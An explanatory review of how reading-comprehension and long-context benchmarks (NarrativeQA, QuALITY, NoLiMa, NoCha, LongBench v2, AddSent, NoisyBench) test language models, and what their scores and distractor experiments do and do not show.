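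Training on both versions of each passage worked much better. The model then answered 13.7% of the SQuAD questions whose evidence was missing and refused 7.7% of the answerable ones. It also improved on a dataset that supplied no training questions. However, the same procedure had removed the evidence there, so the model may have learned partly to spot that kind of edit.

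## Can long documents force a model to read the whole text?

The average SQuAD passage has about five sentences, so a system that picks the sentence most like the question has few wrong ones to choose from. A novel has thousands, and if the evidence for an answer is spread across it, finding one matching sentence should not be enough. Several research groups have built tests on this idea since 2017. Such a test works only if its questions depend on distant parts of the text and a model can't answer them from memory or from the answer options alone.

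### Questions written from plot summaries

For *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (2017), Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues collected 1,567 books and film scripts averaging about 60,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Crowdworkers could not read texts that long, so they wrote 46,765 questions from Wikipedia plot summaries about a hundredth as long. Because they never saw the stories, their questions were unlikely to repeat the stories' wording.

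One question asks how Oscar is related to Dana in *Ghostbusters II*. The summary says Oscar is her son. In the script, a man makes faces at the baby in Dana's buggy and tells her, "That's a good-looking kid you got there", so a reader has to infer the answer.

The networks of 2017 could not process a whole story, so for the full-story test they worked from 200-word chunks that a search picked out using the question's words. The scores measure word overlap (ROUGE-L).

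| System | With the summary | With the full story |
|---|---|---|
| Network given only the question | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Attention Sum Reader | 22.3 | 14.0 |
| Simplified BiDAF | 36.3 | 6.2 |
| Closest phrase in the text, found using the answer | 59.9 | 49.9 |
| People | 57.0 | – |

With the full story, the best network did barely better than one that had only the question. The plan to defeat simple search had worked, at least against the search methods of 2017. But a question can be hard to search for and still depend on only one part of the story. Kočiský and colleagues say that most questions require at least several paragraphs, based on a small check of three films. One of their own examples asks in what year a man named Rogers wakes from a long sleep. A single paragraph gives the year, 2419, and the book's title is *Armageddon 2419 A.D.*

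A model may also be able to answer NarrativeQA questions from memory. Kočiský and colleagues replaced names with markers in their experiments, as Hermann and colleagues had done with CNN articles, but a language model given the original text has the real names. If it was trained on Wikipedia, its training data probably included the summaries that crowdworkers used to write the questions.

### Forty seconds to find the answer

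In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) objected to writing questions from summaries and to using famous stories. They chose texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, mostly science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s, and paid people to read them in full.

1. A writer reads the text and writes ten questions with four options each.
2. Five other people each see the question and options, then get 40 seconds to skim or search the text. The text disappears, and they have five more seconds to answer.
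3. Three to five people read the text without a time limit, answer the question and judge whether it has a single correct answer.
4. The question stays if a majority agree on the answer and consider the question clear. It counts as hard if most of the people in step 2 got it wrong.

Writers earned bonuses for hard questions. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 survived, and half of those were hard.

| Reader | All questions (%) | Hard questions (%) |
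|---|---|---|
| People without a time limit | 93.5 | 89.1 |
| DeBERTa, with 300 words chosen by a search | 55.4 | 46.1 |
| DeBERTa, with no text | 43.3 | 38.2 |
| Random guess | 25.0 | 25.0 |

Choosing the option that shared the most words with the text was right only 26.6% of the time. DeBERTa scored just 12 points higher with the excerpts than without them. It had first trained on RACE, where it may have learned some skill at guessing from the options.

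The hard questions were difficult to answer in a hurry, but most don't seem to require the whole text. The people in step 3 also rated how much of the text each question required, and judged that 26.1% of the hard questions needed at least a third of it, compared with 21.7% of the easy ones. The ratings were subjective and agreement was poor, but they suggest that roughly three-quarters of the hard questions can be answered from less than a third of the text. *L-Eval* (2023), which corrected some of the questions for its own benchmark, likewise found that extracting paragraphs was enough for most of them. It added questions such as who speaks the longest line of dialogue. A program has to scan the whole story to answer that, but doesn't have to understand it.

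Pang and colleagues also ran the search with the correct answer instead of the question, and the best model then scored 78.3% from 300 words. They took the remaining 15-point gap as evidence that the questions require reasoning over the full passage. The gap is hard to interpret, because sentences chosen for their similarity to the correct option also reveal which option is correct. Without that hint, the model might score lower from 300 well-chosen words.

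### Finding a hidden sentence

As language models began to accept much longer inputs, developers needed tests they could make as long as they liked. In the usual one, called "needle in a haystack", they insert a sentence into a long, unrelated text and ask the model about that sentence. Suppose they add "Ines Roth keeps her spare key under the blue bench" to a collection of business essays, then ask where Ines Roth keeps her spare key. Only the added sentence contains her name or mentions a key.

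Chroma, a company that sells search software, notes that the question and the hidden sentence in the original test had words in common. A model could therefore find the answer by picking the sentence most like the question, the same shortcut that worked on SQuAD. The hidden sentence also stands out because it is unrelated to the text around it. A perfect score shows that a model can find a matching sentence in a very long input, which is useful, but the model doesn't have to follow the rest of the text to get that score.

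In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) argued that many other long-text benchmarks also contain such matches, and wrote questions that share almost no words with the hidden sentence. In one variant, the sentence says that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question asks which character cannot eat brandade. To answer, a model has to know that brandade contains fish and connect this to the sentence about veganism.

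GPT-4o answered 99.3% of the questions correctly in short texts and 69.7% in texts of 32,000 tokens. At that length, most of the other models tested lost more than half of their short-text accuracy. The hidden facts and questions stayed the same, so gaps in background knowledge, such as not knowing what brandade is, cannot explain the drop. Accuracy on long texts rose again when Modarressi and colleagues restored some of the words shared by the questions and the hidden facts.

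Small models do much worse. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* gives these percentages for Qwen3-4B on NoLiMa and on a more conventional question-answering test.

| Length in tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| Conventional test (QA-1) | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |

When the input grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model's score fell by 12% on the conventional test and by 87% on NoLiMa. A model's advertised maximum input length, or a good score on a test whose questions share words with the relevant passage, can therefore be a poor guide to how much text the model can use.

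NoLiMa still requires only one sentence of the text. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) extended it to texts of up to a million characters, added items with a second relevant sentence, and required models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to cite the lines they used. On the two-sentence items, models sometimes gave the right answer but cited only part of the evidence. The second sentence in the standard items agrees with common knowledge, so models may have supplied that fact from memory. When the sentence contradicted common knowledge, models more often gave correct answers without the right citations.

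### True and false claims about new novels

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, wanted questions that depended on a whole book and that a model could not answer from memory. They recruited people who had recently read novels published in 2023 or 2024. For each book, a reader wrote pairs of claims about the same event or character, one true and one false. The resulting test, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs about 67 books, which average 98,500 words. Four of the books are classics that serve as a public sample.

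A model receives the whole book and one claim at a time. It gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly. If it guesses "true" with probability *p* whatever the claim, it is right about the true claim with probability *p* and about the false one with probability 1 − *p*, so its chance of getting the pair right is

*p*(1 − *p*)

A model that guesses by coin toss has a *p* of 0.5 and a 25% chance of getting both claims in a pair right. A model that says "true" 90% of the time gets 9% of pairs right, and one that always says "true" gets none, even though it judges half of the claims correctly. This is why the open models tested could score below 25%, with the worst at 3.9%.

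One pair of claims on the NoCha website concerns a fantasy novel in which a character called Nusis examines a key found in a chest. The claims differ over whether she can work out what kind of portal the key opens. A model objected to the true claim on the grounds that the key had not come from that chest, but accepted that it had when checking the false claim. Scoring each claim separately would have given the model half credit, even though its two accounts contradicted each other.

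GPT-4o had the best score, judging both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs. It was right on 77.5% of the true claims and 75.9% of the false ones. The published counts imply that it gave both claims the same verdict, and so got only one right, in 42% of pairs, and that it got both wrong in only 2%. If it had fully understood some events and guessed at random on each claim about the others, the same accuracy on single claims would have given it about 65% of pairs. GPT-4o often seems to have judged whether a claim sounded like the book without checking the detail that made it true or false.

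People who had read the same books agreed with 148 of 152 labels on single claims, or 97.4%. The comparable figure for GPT-4o is its 77% on single claims, rather than its 55.8% on pairs.

For 121 pairs, readers also recorded how much of the book was needed. The table compares the average of six commercial models that had the whole book with GPT-4o given only 50 excerpts chosen by keyword search, about 17% of a book on average.

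| Evidence needed | Share of pairs (%) | Whole book, six models (%) | Excerpts, GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4 | 59.8 | 73.3 |
| One longer passage | 39.7 | 47.6 | 45.8 |
| The book as a whole | 47.9 | 41.6 | 41.4 |

About half of the pairs needed evidence from across the book, a much larger share than in QuALITY. GPT-4o scored 41.4% on the pairs that readers said needed the whole book, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of those pairs may have needed less of the book than the readers thought, but there were only 58 of them.

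Karpinska and colleagues checked the explanations models gave for their correct verdicts. They found errors in 16.9% of Claude 3 Opus's explanations, 21.7% of GPT-4o's and 65.9% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. Judging both claims in a pair correctly is therefore good evidence that a model distinguished them, but weaker evidence that it followed the plot.

### Books that a model already knows

Replacing the names in a famous novel is not enough to prevent recall. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from novels that another benchmark had altered this way, the model identified both the original novels and the changes. This is why the NoCha benchmark relies mainly on new books.

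General knowledge can help even with new books. The six commercial models judged 56.4% of pairs correctly for historical fiction, 46.8% for contemporary fiction and 38.8% for speculative fiction, where the author invents more of the world. The speculative books were the longest, which may have contributed to their low score, but length can't explain why models did better on historical novels than on contemporary ones, which were shorter. Some claims may have been easier, but we would expect this pattern if models relied partly on real-world knowledge.

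The protection is also temporary, because a model trained in 2026 may have seen reviews, plot summaries or the full text of a novel published in 2023. Karpinska and colleagues kept most of NoCha private and planned to add newer books. Their published scores are for models from mid-2024, and a fair test of current models would need novels published after those models were trained.

### What length and position do to accuracy

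NoCha includes four collections of short stories, so Karpinska and colleagues could test the effect of length directly by giving models the same claims with either the relevant story or the whole collection, about 129,000 tokens. The other stories were irrelevant to the claims, so adding them should not have affected accuracy. Claude 3 Opus's accuracy was up to 44.5 percentage points lower with the whole collection. GPT-4o's fell less, and the Gemini models' accuracy was fairly stable.

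Part of this loss could come from failing to find the right story, but a longer input also seems to make the evidence harder to use. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that accuracy fell with length even when models had retrieved the evidence perfectly.

A model's accuracy can also depend on where the evidence is in the text. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that the language models of the time did worse when the relevant information was in the middle of the input than when it was near the beginning or end. Some recent models still show this pattern. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 on BABILong, which hides simple bAbI facts in the text of books. Averaged over inputs of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, both models were least accurate when the fact was near the middle. The size of the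 effect varies, and moving a document among 20 others changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by only about two points.

*GraphNIAH* (2026) tested much longer inputs, increasing them from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, while GPT-5.6-Luna stayed between 38% and 44%. Neither change was statistically significant. The questions were about networks of linked items rather than a story. Even the shortest inputs were longer than most novels, so the results would not show any drop that occurs at shorter lengths.

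### LongBench v2 and the models of 2026

*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) has 503 multiple-choice questions about realistic material, including reports, long conversations and code. The inputs range from 8,000 to 2 million words. When the benchmark appeared, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 57.7%, four points above human experts.

The LongBench v2 experts had 15 minutes per question and could search the documents. At 250 words a minute, they could read 3,750 words in that time, less than half of even the shortest inputs, so a model that beats them has done better than people who had to skim. LongBench v2 uses its time limit to set the human reference score, whereas QuALITY identified hard questions as those that people got wrong under a time limit.

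Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the *LongBench v2* leaderboard with 63.3%, but the newest models listed are from July 2025. It scored 67.2% on inputs below 32,000 words, 56.3% on those between 32,000 and 128,000, and 71.0% on longer ones. The longer inputs came with different kinds of questions, so these scores don't show that length helped. The short-story test is more informative about length because it used the same claims at different lengths.

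Newer models still make many errors on other long inputs. On *LongSocialBench* (2026), which has questions about online discussion threads, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0% when answering directly and 66.7% when reasoning step by step. GPT-5 scored 58.3% and 60.8%. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested flagship models from six companies as question-answering agents. All six did worse with "buried" evidence than with "clean" evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 82.9% to 78.9%, Claude Fable 5 from 89.4% to 77.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 85.2% to 67.5%.

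Agents that can search files don't need to take in a long document at once. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, stored the documents as files that a model could open or search with commands. They regularly compressed the record of what the model had done, so the model usually worked with about 16,000 to 50,000 tokens at a time. With this setup, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost little or no accuracy on tests including LongBench v2, NIAH and BABILong.

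Searching can miss some of the evidence when it is spread out. Banerjee and colleagues found that a similarity search was much more likely to return at least one relevant chunk of text than all the chunks a question required. An agent can search again after finding the first fact, or go through the whole document and take notes. Belcak and colleagues' accuracy results are compatible with either strategy. Researchers would have to examine which parts of a book an agent opened to tell whether it read the whole book or only the pages that matched its search terms.

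## How do large language models score on the original adversarial tests?

Nearly all published re-runs of the old adversarial tests used language models from 2022 to 2024. In these re-runs, a model can seem to give a wrong answer, such as the wrong date, either because something in the passage misled it or because the scoring method marked a correct answer wrong. Passage length can't explain errors on SQuAD, where the average passage has about five sentences.

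In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI models on SQuAD passages altered with AddSentDiverse, a program that Wang and Bansal wrote to produce training data. It inserts a misleading sentence at a random place in the passage and varies the fake answer. With three solved examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 scored 89.6 F1 on ordinary passages and 68.0 on altered ones.

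In *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, the latest version of their study of Wikipedia edits, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026) also ran AddSent on nine language models, placing the misleading sentence at the start of the passage. They scored replies by inclusion match, which counts a reply as correct if it contains any of the reference answers, and reported each model's drop as a percentage of its original score. The table shows the same percentage, calculated here, for the OpenAI models that Ye and colleagues tested.

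| Model | Year | Test | Examples in prompt | Measure | Before → after | Change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 2022 | AddSentDiverse | 3 | F1 | 85.4 → 65.9 | −22.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 2022 | AddSentDiverse | 3 | F1 | 86.6 → 67.7 | −21.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | AddSentDiverse | 3 | F1 | 82.7 → 62.0 | −25.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 2022 | AddSentDiverse | 3 | F1 | 89.6 → 68.0 | −24.1 |
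| gpt-3.5-turbo | 2023 | AddSentDiverse | 3 | F1 | 80.7 → 58.0 | −28.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 2023 | AddSent | 0 | Inclusion match | – | −8.0 |
| Falcon 40B | 2023 | AddSent | 0 | Inclusion match | – | −14.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | AddSent | 0 | Inclusion match | – | −11.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2023 | AddSent | 0 | Inclusion match | – | −7.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | AddSent | 0 | Inclusion match | – | −5.3 |
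| Gemma 2B | 2024 | AddSent | 0 | Inclusion match | – | −4.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 2024 | AddSent | 0 | Inclusion match | – | −11.4 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 | 2024 | AddSent | 0 | Inclusion match | – | −9.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | AddSent | 0 | Inclusion match | – | −10.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, 70B, 405B | 2024 | Adversarial SQuAD, Dynabench | – | – | Plotted only | Lower |

Ye and colleagues concluded that successive GPT models had not become noticeably more robust in reading comprehension. The first five rows fit that conclusion, but they can't be used to rank the models precisely because some models answered far fewer questions than others. Text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo answered all 9,292, while text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 answered 1,000 each and code-davinci-002 answered only 100. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) applied 66 kinds of alteration from the same software toolkit,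 TextFlint. Ye and colleagues cite its finding that GPT models had robustness problems similar to those of fine-tuned models.

Still, these models did better than the systems of 2017. The average score of Jia and Liang's sixteen systems fell by 38% under AddOneSent. This is the closest older result for comparison, because the 9,292 items, from a development set of 10,570 questions, suggest one altered version per question. Wang and Bansal's own test scores are less comparable because the two researchers recorded each model's worst result among several versions.

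Misleading sentences lowered text-davinci-003's score on SQuAD more than any other change that Ye and colleagues tried. With three examples, its score stayed at 89.9 when they changed the order of the sentences. It fell by 7.5 points when they reworded the questions by translating them into another language and back, and by 9.6 when a model replaced some of the question's words. Replacing words lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's score by 28.1 points, more than the misleading sentences did. But replacing a word can change a question's meaning, so some of those losses may be due to flaws in the test.

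### When a wrong answer outscores a right one

Gpt-3.5-turbo's loss is 28% in one half of the table and 9% in the other. The tests used different versions of the model and put the misleading sentence in different places. They also used different measures, each with its own problem.

In the invented passage about Harl, the town replaced its lost lighthouse in 1902. If someone adds the sentence "The village of Norl replaced its lost windmill in 1911" and asks when Harl replaced its lost lighthouse, the reference answer is still "1902".

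| Reply | Right? | Exact match | F1 | Inclusion match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1902 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harl put up the present tower in 1902. | Yes | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1902 or 1911 | Undecided | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1911, not 1902 | No | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1911 | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full sentence has seven scored words, and only one is in the reference, so its precision is 1/7 and its F1 is 0.25. "1911, not 1902" is wrong, but its F1 is 0.5 because it has only three words. Inclusion match correctly gives the sentence full credit, but it gives the same credit to the two replies that name both years.

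Chat models tend to answer in sentences. Without examples, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 55.3 F1 and 27.9 exact match on ordinary SQuAD passages. One example in the prompt raised these scores to 80.3 and 62.1. Ye and colleagues attribute the improvement to shorter answers, and one example can't have taught the model much about reading. Without examples, the score also varied more across the three prompts they tried.

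Wordy replies can also hide the effect of a misleading sentence, because when a correct reply earns only partial credit, switching to a wrong one lowers the score less. Text-davinci-003 lost 11.3 F1 points without examples and 21.6 with three, and the smaller drop probably overstates its robustness. Going from one example to three didn't help it resist the misleading sentences, since its score rose from 88.2 to 89.6 on ordinary passages but fell from 70.8 to 68.0 on altered ones.

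Wu and colleagues checked inclusion match by hand on 468 replies. Of the replies it marked correct, 99.8% were correct, and of those it marked wrong, 95.1% were wrong. The sample probably came from their set of 234 questions about edited passages, since 468 is twice 234. AddSent is designed to always add a rival answer, which Wikipedia edits don't usually do, so a model is more likely to name both answers. Inclusion match would mark such a reply correct, so it may understate the losses in the lower half of the table.

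Another solution is to have a second language model judge the replies. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B as judges on four datasets, and all three gave higher scores than exact match and F1. Judging only the replies that failed exact match gave almost the same results as judging every reply, which reduces the computation needed. A judge can reject a reply such as "1911, not 1902", but facts it learned in training can bias its judgments.

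### Do people get these items right?

Human F1 fell by only 3.4 points on Jia and Liang's AddOneSent test, where crowdworkers had checked the added sentences. A language model's score on AddSent is harder to interpret if people can't answer the altered questions either.

Wu and colleagues tested whether people could answer questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong because of an artificial change, such as a misspelling or paraphrase. For each of 16 kinds of change, they randomly chose 50 such questions in the SQuAD 2.0 format and gave them to human annotators in shuffled order. The annotators answered 28% of the AddSent questions correctly, the lowest figure for any kind of change. For the other 15 kinds, they answered between 46% and 74% correctly.

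Some of these human errors must come from the questions themselves. People still got 40% of the items wrong when the only change was swapping neighboring letters within words, and SQuAD 2.0 includes unanswerable questions that are meant to look answerable. But this doesn't explain why people made so many more errors on AddSent items than on those from the other methods. Some of the sentences AddSent inserted may actually have answered the question, or they may have misled people as well as GPT-3.5. Either way, many of GPT-3.5's failures on AddSent are poor evidence that it reads worse than people.

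Wu and colleagues contrast these results with the 86% of Wikipedia edits that left a question answerable. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they chose edits that had misled encoder models. GPT-3.5 is stronger than most encoder models, so it probably gets more of the clear questions right, and faulty questions then make up a larger share of its failures.

The same study suggests that the language models of 2023 and 2024 had no clear advantage over the best encoder models. On the SQuAD 1.1 version of AddSent, BERT-large lost 26.1% of its F1 score and DeBERTa-large lost 11.5%. Flan-T5 XL, a 3-billion-parameter model whose training included SQuAD, lost 8.1%. Most of the other language models had losses in about the same range as DeBERTa and Flan-T5, but these were measured by inclusion match, which is more forgiving than F1.

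### Llama 3 and the limits of a scatter plot

In 2024, Meta tested Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on Jia and Liang's adversarial version of SQuAD and on questions from Dynabench. The models scored substantially lower on both tests than on ordinary SQuAD, and the pattern was similar for the base models and the versions trained further as assistants.

Meta plotted each model's ordinary score against its adversarial score in a scatter plot. A point on the diagonal means the two scores are equal. The plot is good evidence of which score was lower, but the scores can't be read from it precisely enough to compare with the figures from Ye and colleagues.

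The two adversarial tests also measure different things. Jia and Liang kept SQuAD's questions, so a lower score mostly reflects the added sentence. Dynabench uses different questions that people wrote to be difficult, so a model could score lower on them than on SQuAD without being misled by anything in the passage.

Memorized test items could create a similar gap by raising the ordinary SQuAD score. Meta found a lot of overlap between SQuAD and Llama 3's training text when it counted even small amounts of shared wording, but the overlap didn't seem to improve the score. The models also had no special trouble with PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. Llama 3 could therefore usually tell two similar sentences apart when that was the whole task, even though it scored lower on adversarial SQuAD than on ordinary SQuAD.

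### Wikipedia edits and a loss of 28%

An ordinary edit can add a distractor by accident. A SQuAD passage about University of Chicago graduates mentions Jon Corzine, a chief executive of Goldman Sachs. Another version of the article adds several more financiers, including Jon Winkelreid, a former Goldman Sachs chief operating officer who became chief executive of a different company. When asked which Goldman Sachs CEO attended the university, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B answered "Jon Corzine" from the first version and "Jon Winkelreid" from the second.

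Wu and colleagues report that such edits lowered language models' scores by up to 28.28% in relative terms. Falcon 7B had that largest drop, falling from 32.8% to 23.5%, a net loss of 41 correct answers on a set of 442 questions, 226 of them unanswerable. GPT-4o fell from 80.1% to 75.1% on the same set.

Both this set and the set of 234 answerable questions contain only questions that encoder models missed because of edits.

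1. They ran the encoder models on two versions of each passage.
2. They counted how often a model got a question exactly right with one version but scored below 0.4 F1 with the other. For unanswerable questions, a correct response was to abstain.
3. They called the version with more successes the original and the other one the edited version, then kept only pairs whose "original" was in SQuAD.
4. They removed every question that no encoder model had lost.

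The "edited" passage can therefore be older than the one in SQuAD. More importantly, the selection leaves out the questions that an edit made easier. Suppose 1,000 passages, with one question each, are edited, and a model now misses 20 questions it had answered correctly but correctly answers 15 it had missed. Its accuracy falls by half a percentage point overall, but from 100% to zero on those 20 questions.

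The selection did not involve the language models, so their scores were not guaranteed to fall. The drops show that these models share some of the encoder models' weaknesses, but not how often an edit causes errors. An earlier version of the study by Wu and colleagues reports results on the full sets, which can show this. The table gives the percentage change in each model's score.

| Model | SQuAD 1.1, all | SQuAD 1.1, selected | SQuAD 2.0, all | SQuAD 2.0, selected |
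|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.4 | −15.6 | +0.4 | −9.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −1.0 | −12.1 | −0.4 | −10.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.9 | −8.6 | −0.9 | −7.7 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.4 | −13.2 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Falcon 7B | −0.9 | −6.4 | −5.4 | −28.3 |

Encoder models lost at most 1.5% on the full sets, or 3.1% counting only the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. Ordinary edits therefore rarely cause problems for either kind of model. The selected questions are useful for studying how models fail, but the full sets are better for estimating how a model will perform on later versions of Wikipedia.

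People couldn't correctly answer 29 of the edited items (14%). According to the 2026 version, 26 of those were unanswerable questions, which people might have got wrong even with the original passage. The set of 234 questions comes from SQuAD 1.1 and has no unanswerable questions, so faulty items are less likely to explain GPT-4o's seven-point drop on that set than the 14% would suggest.

Wu and colleagues also tried putting two examples in the prompt, each with an original and an edited passage. On the 234 questions, this reduced the relative loss for five of twelve models. OLMo 7B's relative loss shrank the most, from 8.1% to 0.6%, but only because its score on the original passages fell from 90.2% to 76.5%. Its score on the edited passages also fell. The examples improved scores on edited passages only for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

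### AdversarialQA and the newest models

There is even less evidence about how language models score on AdversarialQA's three question sets. In the earlier version of their study, Wu and colleagues report that Wikipedia edits to the dataset's passages lowered the scores of 13 language models by an average of 11.0% to 12.7%, depending on the set. These figures don't show how well the models answered the questions before the edits.

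These figures may also be too high. In the same table, the average loss on DROP, a dataset of questions that require arithmetic, was 22.2%. In the 2026 version, no model lost more than 10% on DROP, and two gained slightly. Mistral 7B's loss fell from 20.0% to 1.9%. The 2026 version leaves out AdversarialQA.

There appear to be no published AddSent or AdversarialQA results for models from late 2025 or 2026. The newest models in *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise* date from late 2024, and the study tests them only on edited passages. The older scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. Among the study's encoder models, the AddSent loss ranged from 26% for BERT-large to less than half that for DeBERTa-large, a similarly sized model released about two years later.

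## Are newer models still misled by text that resembles an answer?

AddSent's distractors were single sentences, and many were absurd. Tests built for language models use longer and more believable text, from invented encyclopedia articles to whole sets of search results. Scores usually fall most when the added text looks like evidence and least when it has nothing to do with the question. Several of these studies did less than Jia and Liang to check that people could still answer the questions.

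### A false chain of paragraphs

Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, first tested three newer models on the altered HotpotQA paragraphs that Jiang and Bansal had used in 2019, which had misled earlier networks. Scores for Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B did not fall, and two of the models gained about a point of F1. Each of the old paragraphs stood alone, with no link to the other facts in the question, so Bhuiya and colleagues wrote pairs of false paragraphs in which the first leads to the second.

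One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a hockey team, played their home games.

1. The question splits into two parts: which arena the team played its home games in, and how many people that arena seats. The real paragraphs give the Androscoggin Bank Colisée and 3,677 seats.
2. A program changes one detail of the first part, replacing "home" with "playoff".
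3. GPT-4 invents an answer to the altered question, the Maple Leaf Arena, and writes a paragraph in which the team plays its playoff games there.
4. GPT-4 writes a second paragraph, in which the Maple Leaf Arena holds 4,500 spectators.
5. The two false paragraphs replace two of the eight distractor paragraphs that HotpotQA already supplies, so the number of paragraphs stays the same.

A reader who overlooks the word "home" can follow this chain to 4,500. The table gives F1 before and after the replacement. The researchers trained Longformer, an encoder model for long texts, on HotpotQA.

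| Model | Two false paragraphs | Four false paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 47.6 → 36.5 | 40.9 → 26.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.1 → 53.9 | 72.7 → 51.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.9 → 50.1 | 68.7 → 43.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.6 → 56.0 | 78.5 → 43.1 |
| Longformer | 81.0 → 66.1 | 85.1 → 50.7 |
| GPT-4 | 87.1 → 79.9 | 91.1 → 77.0 |

GPT-4 lost 14.1 points when given four false paragraphs, even though it had written them itself. It answered only 250 questions, and these were not the same set the other models answered, so its result is not strictly comparable with theirs. Better prompts did little for Llama 2. Taking the most common of several answers reduced the 13B model's loss from 19.4 points to 16.2.

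The false chain explains only part of the drop in scores. Llama 2 70B lost 15.6 points when the false paragraphs were connected, and still lost 12.8 when they came from different altered questions and had no connection. Mixtral lost 21.1 points with the connection and 17.0 without it, while GPT-3.5 lost slightly more without it. A paragraph that fits the question in all but one detail seems to be enough to mislead a model by itself.

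Bhuiya and colleagues checked for contradictions by hand. They found none in a sample of 100 items with changed names, and discarded 13 of the 132 items with other changes. They then gave five people 49 altered questions, with four or five answer options and only the relevant sentences from each paragraph. On average, each person answered 70.6% correctly, and their combined vote was correct on 84.6%.

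The researchers concluded that people have no difficulty with the false paragraphs, but that seems too generous, since a score of 70.6% is low for such a simplified version of the task. Some of the errors come from the scoring, which marked an answer wrong whenever the person reported a contradiction. But nobody answered the unaltered questions, so the study can't show how many errors the false paragraphs caused. It is good evidence that false paragraphs could mislead GPT-4, but weak evidence that they misled it more often than they would mislead people.

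### Look-alike documents among search results

Many systems now search for documents and pass them to a language model together with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search returns documents that resemble the question, so it often returns some that don't answer it. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyBench, a benchmark that measures the effect of such documents. It adds distracting text to 11 existing datasets, three of which test the use of retrieved documents (SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue).

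Each question comes in four versions: one with no distractors, one with unrelated documents, one with unrelated chat histories, and one with "hard negatives", which look relevant but should not help. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hard negatives for most of the datasets. For the three retrieval datasets, Lee and colleagues reused look-alike documents from the original benchmarks. Each cell below gives the scores with no distractors, unrelated documents, and hard negatives, in that order.

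| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6 / 65.1 / 64.0 | 84.0 / 81.0 / 33.0 | 87.3 / 85.0 / 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4 / 57.2 / 59.2 | 77.0 / 74.0 / 31.0 | 82.0 / 73.7 / 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.4 / 51.2 / 41.4 | 70.0 / 41.0 / 63.3 | 80.0 / 69.0 / 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 / 53.4 / 37.6 | 77.0 / 74.0 / 72.4 | 85.0 / 74.0 / 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 54.4 / 50.2 / 41.5 | 65.0 / 60.0 / 28.0 | 75.0 / 64.0 / 22.2 |
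| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 / 41.2 / 31.7 | 75.8 / 66.0 / 29.0 | 70.0 / 68.0 / 16.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.0 / 32.3 / 21.1 | 73.0 / 71.0 / 26.0 | 60.0 / 45.0 / 8.1 |

Adding look-alike documents lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 50 points on both MultihopRAG and MuSiQue, while adding unrelated documents lowered it by three points or less. Unrelated chats had a similarly small effect, so extra length alone can't explain the large losses. But gpt-oss-120b, which scored lower than Gemini on the unaltered MultihopRAG questions, lost only 4.6 points there from look-alikes. DeepSeek-R1 reversed the usual pattern on MultihopRAG, losing 29 points from unrelated documents and only 6.7 from look-alikes.

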